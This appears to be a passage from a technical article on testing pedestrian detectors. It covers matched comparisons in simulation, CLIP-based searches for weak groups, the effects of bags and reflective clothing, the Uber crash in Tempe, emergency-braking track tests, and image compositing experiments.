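### Two weak models with different causes

Models 9 and 23 had the lowest average IoU, and models 4, 8, 24 and 26 had the highest. The table shows how far each weak model fell behind each strong one.

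| Strong model | Weak model | Plain difference | Matched difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 0.163 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.156 | 0.051 |
| 24 | 9 | 0.174 | 0.023 |
| 26 | 9 | 0.183 | −0.027 |
| 4 | 23 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| 8 | 23 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| 24 | 23 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| 26 | 23 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

After matching, model 9's deficit against model 4 almost disappears, and its deficit against model 26 becomes a small advantage. The network does about as badly on other figures as on model 9 when they appear in similar conditions. Model 23's deficit grows in all four comparisons. It seems to have appeared in slightly easier conditions than the strong models, which hid part of its deficit.

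The matched differences for model 9 are small, and their exact order may be due to chance. The dataset has about 940 entries per 3D model on average. With that many pairs and a standard deviation of 0.3, chance would typically move a mean by about 0.01, and by more if the same walking figure appears in several consecutive images. The contrast between models 9 and 23 is far larger than that.

When a network does poorly on a group, a common response is to add more training images of that group. Gannamaneni and colleagues expect this to be ineffective for model 9, because the network already recognizes this figure about as well as others in the same conditions. Model 9 also appears about as often as models 4 and 24, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the problem. The network still does poorly on model 23 when conditions are similar, and this figure appears only half as often as model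 26, so more images of it could help. They did not retrain the network to test this. There is some reason to doubt it, because the network recognizes model 8 well even though that figure is rare in training.

### Using the people left over

If model 9 isn't the cause, something about its circumstances probably is, and we can use the pairing to look for it. Some members of the larger group are the nearest neighbour of one or more people in the smaller group. The rest form the residual set.

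Model 4 has more entries than model 9. The model 4 pedestrians that resembled a model 9 pedestrian had a mean IoU of 0.412, and the rest had a mean of 0.599. So model 4's high score disappears when it appears in conditions similar to model 9's. The split gave similar results for models 24 and 26.

Model 8 has fewer entries than model 9, so this time the matching splits the model 9 figures instead. Those that resembled a model 8 figure had a mean IoU of 0.509, compared with 0.391 for the rest. The method never uses IoU to choose pairs, so the gap doesn't come from sorting the figures by their IoU.

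The hard cases are therefore concentrated among the model 9 figures without a close counterpart in model 8. An engineer can compare the recorded properties of these figures with those of the paired ones. If most of the unpaired figures are half-hidden, for instance, the next step would be to hide other models to the same degree and see whether their IoU falls too. Gannamaneni and colleagues stop at the smaller dataset and do not identify the cause.

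### Why a matched pair is weaker than an edit

Matching compares two existing images, usually of different streets, instead of editing one, so the images are made comparable only in the five chosen properties. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, a post about the 2021 work, gives location, contrast and occlusion as an example of features that might together cause a failure. The five properties include distance, position in the image and occlusion, but not contrast. If model 23 stood in front of dark walls more often than the other models, that could explain part of its deficit.

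Even the recorded properties match only roughly. The distances in the dataset run up to 100, presumably in metres, so 15 metres between two far-off pedestrians adds only 0.15 to the gap. A follow-up test could place models 4 and 23 in turn at many identical spots, as in the 2021 test, and subtract the results. If the difference stayed near 0.22, neither contrast with the street nor loose matching could explain it, though the cause could still be model 23's body, clothes or hair.

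### People the network missed completely

Gannamaneni and colleagues left out every pedestrian with an IoU of zero, so their results don't explain complete misses. The average confidence scores in the fog experiment don't explain them either.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 100 | 100 |
| Missed completely | 30 | 5 |
| Mean IoU of the others | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Mean IoU of all | 0.42 | 0.55 |

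Model A looks slightly better than model B when the missed people are excluded, but it is clearly worse when they are included, and a vehicle using it would miss pedestrians six times as often. Model 9's matched deficit of 0.009 is compatible with either situation.

Matching can't fix this, because the missing entries aren't a random sample. If the network finds distant figures of model A only when their clothes stand out from the background, all the distant model A figures left in the data have good contrast. Pairing them with distant model B figures then compares the easy cases of one model with the ordinary cases of the other. It would be better to keep the missed people in the data with an IoU of 0 and report the miss rate of the matched groups separately, though this would still leave out anyone too well hidden for the sensor's rays to hit.

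### Matching can remove a real effect

Three of the five matching properties (visibility, pixel count and box area) depend partly on the figure's height. Matching on them removes any disadvantage a figure has from being small, so the result is closer to a direct effect than a total effect.

Six of the 26 pedestrian models are children, but the 2023 paper identifies them all only by number. If model 9 is a child, its low IoU could come largely from its height, and the matched difference would therefore be near zero. The matching would also be rough, because an adult at the same distance as a child can't have the same pixel height.

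The matching therefore suggests only that model 9 does not cause the low IoU other than through the matched properties. To estimate the total effect of a figure's build, an engineer should match only on properties that the build can't affect, such as where the person stands. The original matching is more useful for choosing training data. If small size is the problem, images of any small figures might help, whether or not they show model 9.

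### Looking for weak groups in photographs

The matching study started from 3D pedestrian models already known to get poor results. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) search for the weak groups automatically in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*. They also work with photographs, where nobody has recorded the pedestrians' properties, so they cut out each pedestrian and use CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to choose between labels such as "young" and "adult". They turn each person's IoU into a yes-or-no error, so people missed by the network being tested now count.

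A search algorithm called SliceLine then tests every label and every combination of two. It ranks the groups by

score = 0.95 × (e − ē) / ē − 0.05 × (N − n) / n

where e is the error rate of the group, ē the average error rate, n the size of the group and N the number of people in total. The second term penalizes small groups. A group with twice the average error rate and a tenth of the people scores 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50. One with three times the average error rate but only 2% of the people scores 1.90 − 2.45 = −0.55, and so ranks lower.

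CLIP makes many mistakes, which usually blur the difference between groups. To correct for this, Gannamaneni and colleagues checked 60 images per label by hand and estimated what share of each label was right. With p as that share for people who received the label and q for people who did not, the corrected error rate is

e_corrected = [q × e(labelled) − (1 − p) × e(not labelled)] / (p + q − 1)

For example, suppose that the network fails on 20% of the people labelled as wearing dark clothes and 10% of the others, and that p = 0.8 and q = 0.7. The corrected rate for people who really wear dark clothes is (0.14 − 0.02) / 0.5 = 24%. The formula assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the tested network's. When p + q is close to 1, the labels carry almost no information and the method discards the group.

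They tested the correction on 202,599 portraits with known labels, using a classifier that often failed to recognize people in hats as people. For women in hats, the uncorrected error rate was 38%, the corrected rate 61% and the true rate 69%. For beardless people in hats, the correction gave too high a rate, 69% when the true rate was 51%. The six worst groups according to the true labels were all among the seven that the method ranked highest.

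The search then covered three networks. Of these, only Faster R-CNN is a box-drawing detector, while SETR and Panoptic-FCN label pixels.

| Network | Images | Average error | Worst group among the top five | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | BDD100k, street scenes | 5.7% | Not blurry, partly hidden | 22.1% |
| SETR | Cityscapes, street scenes | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin | 10.5% |
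| Panoptic-FCN | RailSem19, railway scenes | 64.4% | Young, dark skin | 100% |

Some of these results are doubtful. All five of the top groups for Faster R-CNN contain the label "not blurry", which would mean the detector has more trouble with sharp pedestrians than with blurred ones. Only 48% of the people with that label were sharp, and 71% of those labelled blurry were blurry. The correction therefore divides by 0.19, which magnifies small errors about fivefold. For the worst railway group, the reported gap to the average implies an error rate of 110%, apparently capped at 100%.

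The result for skin colour in Cityscapes is the opposite of the one in CARLA, where the white-skinned models mostly did worse. The networks and images differ, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But only 55% of the Cityscapes pedestrians labelled dark-skinned were dark-skinned, and the search doesn't match people on distance or lighting, so the Cityscapes result is a reason to investigate SETR further but not evidence that skin colour causes its errors.

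Gannamaneni and colleagues also removed small pedestrians from the search because neither CLIP nor people could label them reliably, and because size would have dominated the ranking. Counting missed people fills one gap in the 2023 study, but the search still leaves out the distant pedestrians that a network is most likely to miss.

They suggest matching as a possible way to find the root cause of a weak group. On photographs, it would have to rely on CLIP's labels. In the railway images, 42% of the "young" labels were correct. If other labels were as unreliable, many pairs of pedestrians with matching labels would actually differ in the labelled attributes.

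## What pedestrians carry and wear

Photographs can mislead even when their labels are accurate, because what people carry and wear tends to vary with the weather, the season and who they are with. Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2018) faced this problem in *It's Not All About Size*, which studies how clothing, bags and other attributes relate to detection errors. They added 16 attributes to the 392,000 pedestrian boxes in JAAD, a set of driving videos from several countries. The attributes include dark clothing, long coats, hoods, the direction a person faces, and whether a bag hangs from the shoulder, elbow, hand or back.

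### Bags and umbrellas in driving videos

Rasouli and colleagues trained and tested seven detectors: three older programs (ACF+, LDCF+ and LDCF++) and four neural networks (RPN, SDS-RPN, SDS-RCNN and MS-CNN). They trained them on about 6,500 pedestrian samples from videos in mixed weather. For both training and testing, they kept only people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 75% visible, and they left out videos shot at night or in heavy rain.

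They used the log-average miss rate so that the results would not depend on one confidence threshold. The experimenter varies the threshold, records the miss rate at several fixed levels of false alarms, and averages these rates on a logarithmic scale. Miss rates of 40%, 20% and 10% then average to 20%, rather than the ordinary mean of 23.3%. For the attributes, the levels ranged from one false alarm per 10,000 images to one per image.

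All seven detectors had their highest miss rates on rare attributes such as children, backpacks and umbrellas. The ranking of the detectors also changed with the attribute. MS-CNN did best overall in mixed weather, by up to two percentage points over SDS-RCNN, but SDS-RCNN did better on children, people seen from behind, and people with umbrellas or backpacks.

These are associations. People open umbrellas when it rains, and rain also blurs the view, darkens the sky and makes the road shine. Reflections on a wet road can also cause false alarms, which the log-average miss rate limits. If the false alarms come from the same rainy images, the detector needs a higher threshold to stay within the limit, and so it misses more people. The detector could then score badly on umbrella carriers even if the umbrella itself did no harm. Backpacks have a similar problem because they are most visible from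 behind. SDS-RCNN's advantages on backpacks and on people seen from behind may be largely the same advantage. Rasouli and colleagues acknowledge that the attributes often appear together and that their effects are very hard to separate.

Newer work on pose has the same problem in reverse, because some of what looks like an effect of pose could come from bags. Khoshkdahan and colleagues labelled bent elbows and hidden joints, among other things, but a person carrying a bag on their forearm bends the elbow, and the bag may hide the wrist.

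Rasouli and colleagues suspect that the detectors do poorly on rare attributes because the training data contained few examples of them. That is plausible, although the CARLA network described earlier recognized one rare pedestrian model well. Common objects caused a different error. Nearly half the pedestrians in JAAD carry a bag or backpack, and the detectors often drew their box around a handbag instead of the person holding it. SDS-RCNN boxed a bag or a body part more often than MS-CNN did. A detector trained on so many people with bags might treat a bag as evidence of a person. An experimenter could test this by removing the person from the image and leaving the bag.

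A carried object can also cause a good detection to be scored as a miss. Suppose a person with an umbrella has a true box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of 80 by 130 pixels that includes the umbrella. The IoU is 4,000 / 10,400, or about 0.38, which fails the usual requirement of 0.5. With a confidence score of 0.9, the target response is only 0.35, even though the detector has detected the person. An engineer who saw only the miss would look for a failure to detect the person, when the fault is that the box is too large.

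Rasouli and colleagues did deliberately change one thing, the training data. They trained detectors on JAAD videos and tested them on Caltech, a set of images from sunny Los Angeles. MS-CNN's miss rate was 7% lower after training in mixed weather than in clear weather only, even though the test images all showed clear weather. The researchers credit the more diverse data. But videos shot in rain and snow also contain more umbrellas, hoods and heavy coats, so we can't tell from this comparison whether varied weather or varied clothing helped.

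### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The crash alone does not show that the bicycle changed her outline and stopped the software from recognizing a pedestrian.

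The order of events gives some support to this idea. The car's radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle, according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn’t Designed to See Jaywalkers*. The classification then changed several times. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. The NTSB's preliminary report, which KQED quotes, had given a slightly different order, with unknown object first, then vehicle, then bicycle, but neither sequence includes "pedestrian".

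At 43 miles per hour, the speed KQED mentions, a car covers about 108 metres in 5.6 seconds and 23 metres in 1.2 seconds. Braking at a steady 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 26 metres to stop. The sensors therefore detected her in ample time for the car to stop, but the software did not predict a collision until it was too late to avoid one.

The NTSB instead attributed the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to her crossing away from a crosswalk. Its investigators wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Streetsblog, 2019). According to the article *Blind Spot*, the software also restarted its tracking each time it changed her class, and so failed to detect that she was moving into the car's lane. On this account, someone crossing at the same place with empty hands could have died too.

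The crash alone isn't enough to determine how much the bicycle contributed, because there was no second approach on the same road without it. Experimenters could start by replaying the recorded approach through the original software in four versions: with and without the bicycle, and with and without a crosswalk on the software's map. They would have to remove the bicycle from the radar and laser data as well as the camera images, or the sensor data would conflict. If removing the bicycle helped only when the map had a crosswalk, the two causes would interact, and it would be a mistake to attribute the crash to either one alone.

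Uber kept the scene the same and changed the software. According to Fortune (2019), it told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If the claim is right, at least one program could identify her correctly despite the bicycle. But Uber had made extensive changes, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered, and it is little evidence of how the old software would have treated her without the bicycle.

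### An experiment with a bag

Bags are easier to study than bicycles because a person can carry one without changing much else. The basic comparison uses the same person, pose and scene, with and without a bag. This comparison alone can't establish whether a change in the detector's output occurs because the bag hides part of the torso, changes the person's outline, or adds another object near the person.

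A control object helps to separate the effect of clutter from the effect of the bag's contact with the body. The experimenter places the same bag beside the person, with a small gap, so that it covers as many pixels as when carried but doesn't hide the torso or alter the outline. Any drop in the detector's response with the bag there comes from clutter, and any further drop when the person carries the bag comes from its contact with the body.

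The experimenter can divide that further drop by cutting the bag along the edge of the body. Suppose 800 of the bag's 1,200 pixels lie over the torso and the other 400 stick out to the side. One version of the image keeps only the part over the torso. Another keeps only the part that sticks out, as if the person wore the bag behind their back. Each piece has its own control, the same shape placed beside the body. The responses below are invented, and the response without any bag is 0.90.

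| Object | On the body | Beside the body | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bag, 1,200 pixels | 0.62 | 0.87 | −0.25 |
| Part over the torso, 800 pixels | 0.81 | 0.88 | −0.07 |
| Part sticking out, 400 pixels | 0.77 | 0.89 | −0.12 |

Carrying the bag lowers the detector's response by 0.28. Clutter accounts for 0.03 of this, hiding the torso for 0.07 and changing the outline for 0.12. This leaves an interaction of −0.06, meaning that hiding the torso and changing the outline together lower the response by more than the sum of their separate effects. An engineer with these figures would look for training images of people with odd outlines before images of people with hidden torsos. If hiding the torso had accounted for 0.25 and changing the outline for nothing, the engineer would look for hidden torsos first.

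The true box should enclose only the body in every version, and the experimenter should record IoU and confidence separately. A bag standing on the pavement looks more natural than one hanging in mid-air beside the person, but it is farther from the torso, so it would be sensible to try both positions, on both sides of the person. Replacing the bag with a plain box of the same size and colour would show whether the detector responds to bags in particular, as the errors with handbags in JAAD suggest it might.

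An experimenter who adds a bag to an image must also decide whether to change the person's pose, since people lean away from a heavy bag and bend an arm to hold it. Keeping the pose fixed measures the direct effect of the bag, while adjusting it measures the total effect of carrying one. Someone choosing where to collect more street images would probably want the total effect.

The images could come from a simulator, an image generator (which may alter more than the bag) or a camera on a tripod pointed at a shop dummy. None of these is expensive, yet no published study appears to have made the full comparison on a pedestrian detector. The closest tests used whole cars on a track. In Canada, engineers dressed an adult dummy in a hat and dark jacket and gave it a bag and an umbrella. All five cars tested with it avoided fewer collisions than they had with the plain dummy. Four things had changed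 at once, but two of the cars had avoided every collision when the dummy had only the hat, jacket and bag, so the umbrella seems to have made the difference for those two. The engineers did not test an umbrella beside the dummy as a control, so it remains unclear whether the umbrella affected the cars by hiding the head and shoulders, changing the outline or adding an object.

### Reflective clothing on the test track

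Clothing is easier to change on a dummy than in an image, and a dummy can repeat the same walk in every outfit. Kidd and Spivey (2025) dressed a dummy in different outfits for *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research organisation. They tested automatic emergency braking, which applies a car's brakes when it detects an imminent collision, in the 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester.

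Each car drove at 40 km/h (25 mph) towards a crosswalk in the dark while an adult dummy crossed from one side or the other. The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. The jacket and strips were retroreflective, which means they returned light towards its source and so shone brightly in headlights. Lamps provided 0, 10 or 20 lux at the crosswalk, and US federal guidance recommends 20. The two directions, three light levels and four outfits gave 24 combinations with low beams, and Kidd and Spivey added two with high beams and black clothing.

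The researchers planned up to three runs per combination but ended the series early if a car failed to respond, or almost stopped, twice in a row. This left 167 runs in total. The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its 55 runs, the CX-5 in 88% of 59, and the Forester in one of 53 (2%). IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average speed reduction for each outfit and light level.

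| Outfit | Added light | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | none | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black | 10 lux | 9% | 31% | 100% |
| Black | 20 lux | 39% | 84% | 100% |
| Jacket | none | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| Jacket | 10 lux | 0% | 58% | 100% |
| Jacket | 20 lux | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Strips | none | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Strips | 10 lux | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Strips | 20 lux | 0% | 0% | 100% |
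| White | none | 0% | 38% | 100% |
| White | 10 lux | 95% | 33% | 100% |
| White | 20 lux | 62% | 32% | 100% |
| Black, high beams | none | 40% | 68% | 100% |

Any figure below 100% includes at least one collision, and the averages hide how much the runs varied.

The strips make the cleanest comparison, because Kidd and Spivey added them to the same black clothes. At 20 lux, the strips took the CX-5 from a reduction of 84% to none, and the CR-V from 39% to none. In the dark, they had no measurable effect on the CR-V, but that car hadn't braked for plain black clothing either, so the strips couldn't reduce its braking. The strips appear to be more harmful in the light only because the cars brake more for plain black clothing there.

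The zeros for the strips are unlikely to be bad luck, as are the CR-V's zeros with the jacket. The strips appeared in six combinations of light and direction, probably with two runs in most of them, so each car had about twelve runs. If a car really braked for the strips a quarter of the time, and the runs were independent, the probability of twelve failures in a row would be about 3%. The CR-V's 95% and 62% for white clothing, however, come from only about four runs each, and differences like this could easily be chance.

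The reflective jacket had opposite effects on the CX-5 at different light levels. Compared with plain black clothing, it increased the car's speed reduction by 23 percentage points in the dark and 27 at 10 lux, but decreased it by 22 at 20 lux. Testing at only one light level would therefore have suggested a simple effect that did not hold at all three.

### Why might the strips fail?

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the braking systems may have treated the strips on black clothing as a segmented form rather than a complete human one. Kidd also said in the IIHS announcement that the moving strips "probably confounded their sensors". These are conjectures, and the study describes the reason as unclear, but the tests do contain some evidence about it.

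The idea that reflective strips break up a pedestrian's outline fits the CX-5's results fairly well. The car braked for the reflective jacket, which covers the upper body in one piece, but not for the strips, so bright material alone doesn't seem to prevent detection. The CR-V braked for neither, so its failures are more likely to involve reflective material in general. Its camera may shorten its exposure to compensate for the bright cloth and fail to capture the dark parts of the dummy.

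Testing other outfits could separate the explanations. A single block of reflective material on the chest, with the same area as the strips, would keep the brightness but remove the segmentation. Matt white strips in the same pattern would do the reverse. Moving the dummy across the road with its limbs still would show whether it matters that the strips swing. If the CX-5 braked for the block and failed for the matt strips, the conjecture would look much stronger.

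Kidd and Spivey also left open whether strips are less harmful on the bright clothing that road workers normally wear. AAA, the American motorists' association, has since tested four other cars with a dummy in such clothing (*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems*, 2025). The dummy wore either ordinary clothes or a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material. The fluorescent outfit met ANSI Class 3, a US standard for high-visibility clothing. Each car made five runs at 40 km/h with the dummy in each outfit, by day and by night. At night the cars used low beams, and there was no street lighting. The table gives the number of runs in which the car avoided the dummy.

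| Car | Day, ordinary | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Together, the four cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 night runs with ordinary clothes and 13 of 20 with high-visibility clothes. Although these totals are similar, the Accord did worse with high-visibility clothes. It braked in three runs when the dummy wore ordinary clothes, though one still ended in a collision at 17.5 km/h, but it gave no warning and never braked when the dummy wore high-visibility clothes.

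Five runs with each outfit is a small sample. If the outfit made no difference to the Accord, which braked in three of its ten night runs, all three would fall in the ordinary-clothes group by chance one time in twelve. The Malibu's improvement is even weaker evidence. AAA also finished the runs in ordinary clothes before changing the outfit, so anything that drifted during the evening, such as the last light in the sky, changed along with the clothes. Alternating the outfits, or returning to ordinary clothes at the end, would have guarded against this.

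The Accord's result is more believable because the CR-V, another Honda, did not respond to the reflective jacket at any light level in the IIHS tests. By day, the Accord did equally well with both outfits, first warning the driver at about 17 to 18 metres, so the shape and colour of the clothes don't prevent detection in daylight. The reflected headlight beam is the obvious possible explanation for its result in the dark, but darkness also changes much else in a camera image.

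### A test of the whole car

Both sets of tests measured what the car did. Its braking depends on the headlights, the sensors, the program that detects and classifies people, the program that predicts their path, and a rule for when to brake. If only the dummy's clothes change between runs, a difference in braking is good evidence that the clothes affected it, but doesn't show at which stage.

The cars in the IIHS study also had different sensors. All three had at least one forward-facing camera, and two also had radar. If the radar picked up the dummy after the camera had lost it, the car might still brake, and the test would show no effect of clothing even though the camera network had failed. A buyer can learn a good deal from the Forester's nearly perfect record about how that car performs in these conditions, but not how strongly its camera network responded to the strips.

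A braking rule can also magnify a small change in detection. For example, a car might brake only after detecting a person in five consecutive frames. If its detector finds the dummy in 95% of frames, and the frames are independent, the chance of finding it in all five is 77%. At 80% per frame, the chance is only 33%. Real frames are not independent, since a detector that misses someone in one frame will often miss them in the next. Even so, a car may never brake for a person in a particular outfit even though its detector finds them most of the time.

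AAA's measurements offer some evidence about the later stages, because they include the distance at which each car warned the driver as well as the distance at which it braked. At night, the Malibu's warnings came at an average of 14.3 metres with high-visibility clothes and 10.8 metres with ordinary ones, leaving out the run without a warning. Yet it began braking at about the same distance, 7.5 metres with high-visibility clothes and 7.9 metres with ordinary ones. Earlier recognition, if that is what the earlier warnings reflect, didn't lead to earlier braking. In the run with the earliest warning, at 18.1 metres, the car braked latest, at 6.1 metres, and hit the dummy at 16.5 km/h.

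By day, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, the Tesla warned the driver in all five runs but never braked automatically. AAA's drivers released the accelerator after each warning, as the test procedure required, and the car slowed gently because its motor recovers energy when the pedal is up. That was enough to avoid the dummy in three runs, by 14 to 22 centimetres, but in the other two the car hit it at about 26 km/h. At night, with the same clothes, the car braked automatically every time. The daytime warnings came at 24 to 27 metres, so the Tesla had evidently registered an obstacle, and poor detection is unlikely to explain why it didn't brake. AAA says the gentle slowing had made automatic braking unnecessary, which fits the three near misses but not the two collisions.

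An experimenter needs a detector's own output to find out how the clothing affects it. A separate camera mounted behind the windscreen during the same runs would provide matched images of the dummy in each outfit, which could be fed to any detector whose boxes and scores are open to inspection. The results would describe only that detector and camera. Studying the network inside the CR-V or the CX-5 would require Honda or Mazda to release the boxes and scores from the runs, and the IIHS announcement includes no explanation from either company.

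## Pasting and blending people into other scenes

With compositing, an experimenter cuts a person out of one photograph and pastes them into another to get matched images without a test track or a simulator. The person and the street are both real, but the detector may respond to the artificial join between them.

### The mask and the formula

A composite needs a foreground F that contains the person, a background B, and a mask that gives every pixel a value a between 0 and 1. Each pixel of the new image I is then

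I = aF + (1 − a)B

A pixel comes from the person where a is 1 and from the background where a is 0. Values in between mix the two. Suppose the person's coat has a brightness of 40 and the road behind it 180, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A pixel with a = 0.75 then has a brightness of 75, and one with a = 0.5 has a brightness of 110.

These intermediate values have two very different uses. One is to make a soft edge, where a falls from 1 inside the body to 0 over a few pixels along the outline. Real photographs have similar edges, because a pixel on the outline usually receives light from both the coat and the road.

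Fading lowers a over the whole body. At a = 0.5, the entire coat has a brightness of 110, its contrast with the road falls from 140 to 70, and the road markings show through it. Ordinary photographs contain almost no half-transparent people, so a weak response to one is hard to interpret. Fading also simulates fog poorly, because fog mixes the person's light with its own grey rather than with the background behind them.

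### Three ways to join a person to a street

Plain pasting uses only the mask values 0 and 1. It leaves the person's pixels unchanged, but the outline is unnaturally sharp, and a mask that is one pixel too wide also copies a rim of the original street. The person also keeps the lighting, colour cast and sharpness of the original photograph.

Feathering softens the edge of the mask. This hides the sharp step between the person and the new background, but it blurs the outline and can fade thin parts of the body. If the soft edge reaches two pixels inwards from each side, every pixel of a wrist four pixels wide is mixed with the background.

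Poisson blending, also called gradient-domain blending, works with the differences between neighbouring pixels. It fixes the border of the pasted region to the colours of the new background and then chooses the pixels inside to make this sum as small as possible:

sum over neighbouring pixels p and q of [(I_p − I_q) − (F_p − F_q)]²

The result keeps the person's outlines and the folds and creases in their clothes, but their overall brightness shifts towards that of the new surroundings. The invented example below shows a row of five pixels, with three of coat in the middle and one of street at each end.

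| | Street | Coat | Coat | Coat | Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| New street, plain pasting | 180 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| New street, Poisson blending | 180 | 105 | 90 | 75 | 120 |

The new street is brighter than the old one by 80 at the left end and by 20 at the right. Poisson blending adds a correction that falls steadily from 80 to 20 across the row, so an evenly dark coat becomes lighter, especially on the left. Plain pasting leaves the coat unchanged, but its contrast with the street rises from 60 to 140 on the left and 80 on the right. Poisson blending keeps the contrast closer to the original, at 75 and 45, but changes the coat, so neither method changes only the scene.

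### Changing the scene or the person

Compositing can test how much a detector relies on context, meaning everything in the image outside the body, by keeping the person and changing the background. It can also test how much the detector relies on the person's appearance, by changing the person against the same background. In both cases, the person's position and height in pixels should stay the same.

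Suppose a detector's response is 0.90 for person A, photographed in a shopping street, and 0.70 for person B, photographed beside a hedge. The difference of 0.20 could come from the people or the places, so an experimenter pastes each person into both scenes.

This experiment needs a null edit, in which the experimenter pastes each person back into their own scene. The experimenter should photograph each place from a tripod with nobody there and use the empty picture as the background, so that the null edit includes the effects of an imperfect mask, a blurred outline and a missing shadow. The person's original photograph won't work as the background, because F and B would then be equal at every pixel and the formula would return the original image whatever the mask. The responses below are invented.

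| | Shopping street | Hedge | Effect of the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A, pasted | 0.86 | 0.78 | −0.08 |
| Person B, pasted | 0.80 | 0.66 | −0.14 |
| Effect of being person B | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.06 (interaction) |

Each null edit lowers the response by 0.04, from 0.90 to 0.86 for A and from 0.70 to 0.66 for B. The response to the composite of A at the hedge is 0.12 lower than the response to A's original photograph, but a third of that drop comes from pasting. Compared with A's null edit, which is also a composite, the drop is 0.08. On average, the hedge lowers the response by 0.11 and replacing A with B lowers it by 0.09, which together account for the 0.20 difference between the original photographs.

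The null edit can still understate the harm pasting does, because the light on person A comes from the right direction in the shopping street but may not at the hedge.

A new background also changes what is directly behind the body. If person B wears a dark green coat, the hedge may lower the response simply because it makes the outline hard to see, and not because of the wider scene. Two more composites would help separate these explanations, one replacing the background only inside the person's box and the other only outside it. A lower response to the first would point to contrast or clutter near the body, and a lower response to the second would point to the wider scene. Both composites add a join along the edge of the box, which needs its own null edit.

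### An elephant in a living room

The best-known pasting experiment concerns objects in general, but it is directly relevant to pedestrians because it shows that a pasted object can change the detection of things it doesn't touch. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an object out of one COCO photograph, using the mask supplied in the dataset, and pasted it into another. They moved it across the image in steps of 10 pixels, which gave about a thousand composites for a typical pair of photographs.

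Rosenfeld and colleagues used five detectors trained on COCO: two versions of Faster R-CNN, two of Mask R-CNN and one of SSD. The detectors' mean average precision ranged from 21 to 43. The strongest, a Faster R-CNN, produced the example in the paper's title. When they moved an image of an elephant around a photograph of a living room, the detector missed the elephant in several places and labelled it a chair in another. It also missed a cup and a book that it had found in the original photograph, and changed the label of a chair to "couch".

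Such pictures show what can happen but not how often. For that, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of 5 pixels and compared the boxes before and after. They paired each original box with a box of the same class in the composite and calculated

match score = sum of the IoUs of all pairs / the larger of n and m − 1

where n is the number of boxes in the original and m the number in the composite. Subtracting 1 allows for the pasted object's own box. A score of 1 means that every original box stayed exactly where it was. They counted a position as affected if the score fell below a threshold. The table gives the share of affected positions.

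| Positions included | Threshold 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3% | 20.6% | 31.3% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| No object more than 20% covered | 3.1% | 6.7% | 8.2% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
| No object covered at all | 2.4% | 4.5% | 4.95% | 9% | 22.4% |

At an IoU threshold of 0.5, covering other objects explains most of the effect, since the share falls from 20.6% to 4.5% without it. The remaining 4.5% is surprising. The figures for 0.99 are less alarming than they look, because moving a 40-pixel-wide box sideways by a quarter of a pixel brings its IoU below 0.99.

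It is unclear how severe the changes are, because the paper describes the threshold in two ways. In the text, it applies to the average over all boxes. A scene with ten objects could then lose one completely and still score 0.9, so a score below 0.5 would mean serious disruption. In the caption of the results, the threshold is the minimum overlap for a single pair of boxes, so one lost object would be enough to fall below it. Rosenfeld and colleagues also don't name the detector used for these figures.

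They propose several causes. The pasted object may hide part of another one, or create a combination that was absent from the training images, such as an elephant among books. The sharp edges of the cut-out may be unlike anything in ordinary photographs. Detectors also shrink the image in stages, so moving an object by a few pixels can change the network's output considerably.

Non-maximum suppression could spread a pasted object's effect across the image. For example, the detector might have deleted box B as a duplicate of box A in the original image. If the pasted object hides A, B survives and may delete a third box, C, which the pasted object does not touch.

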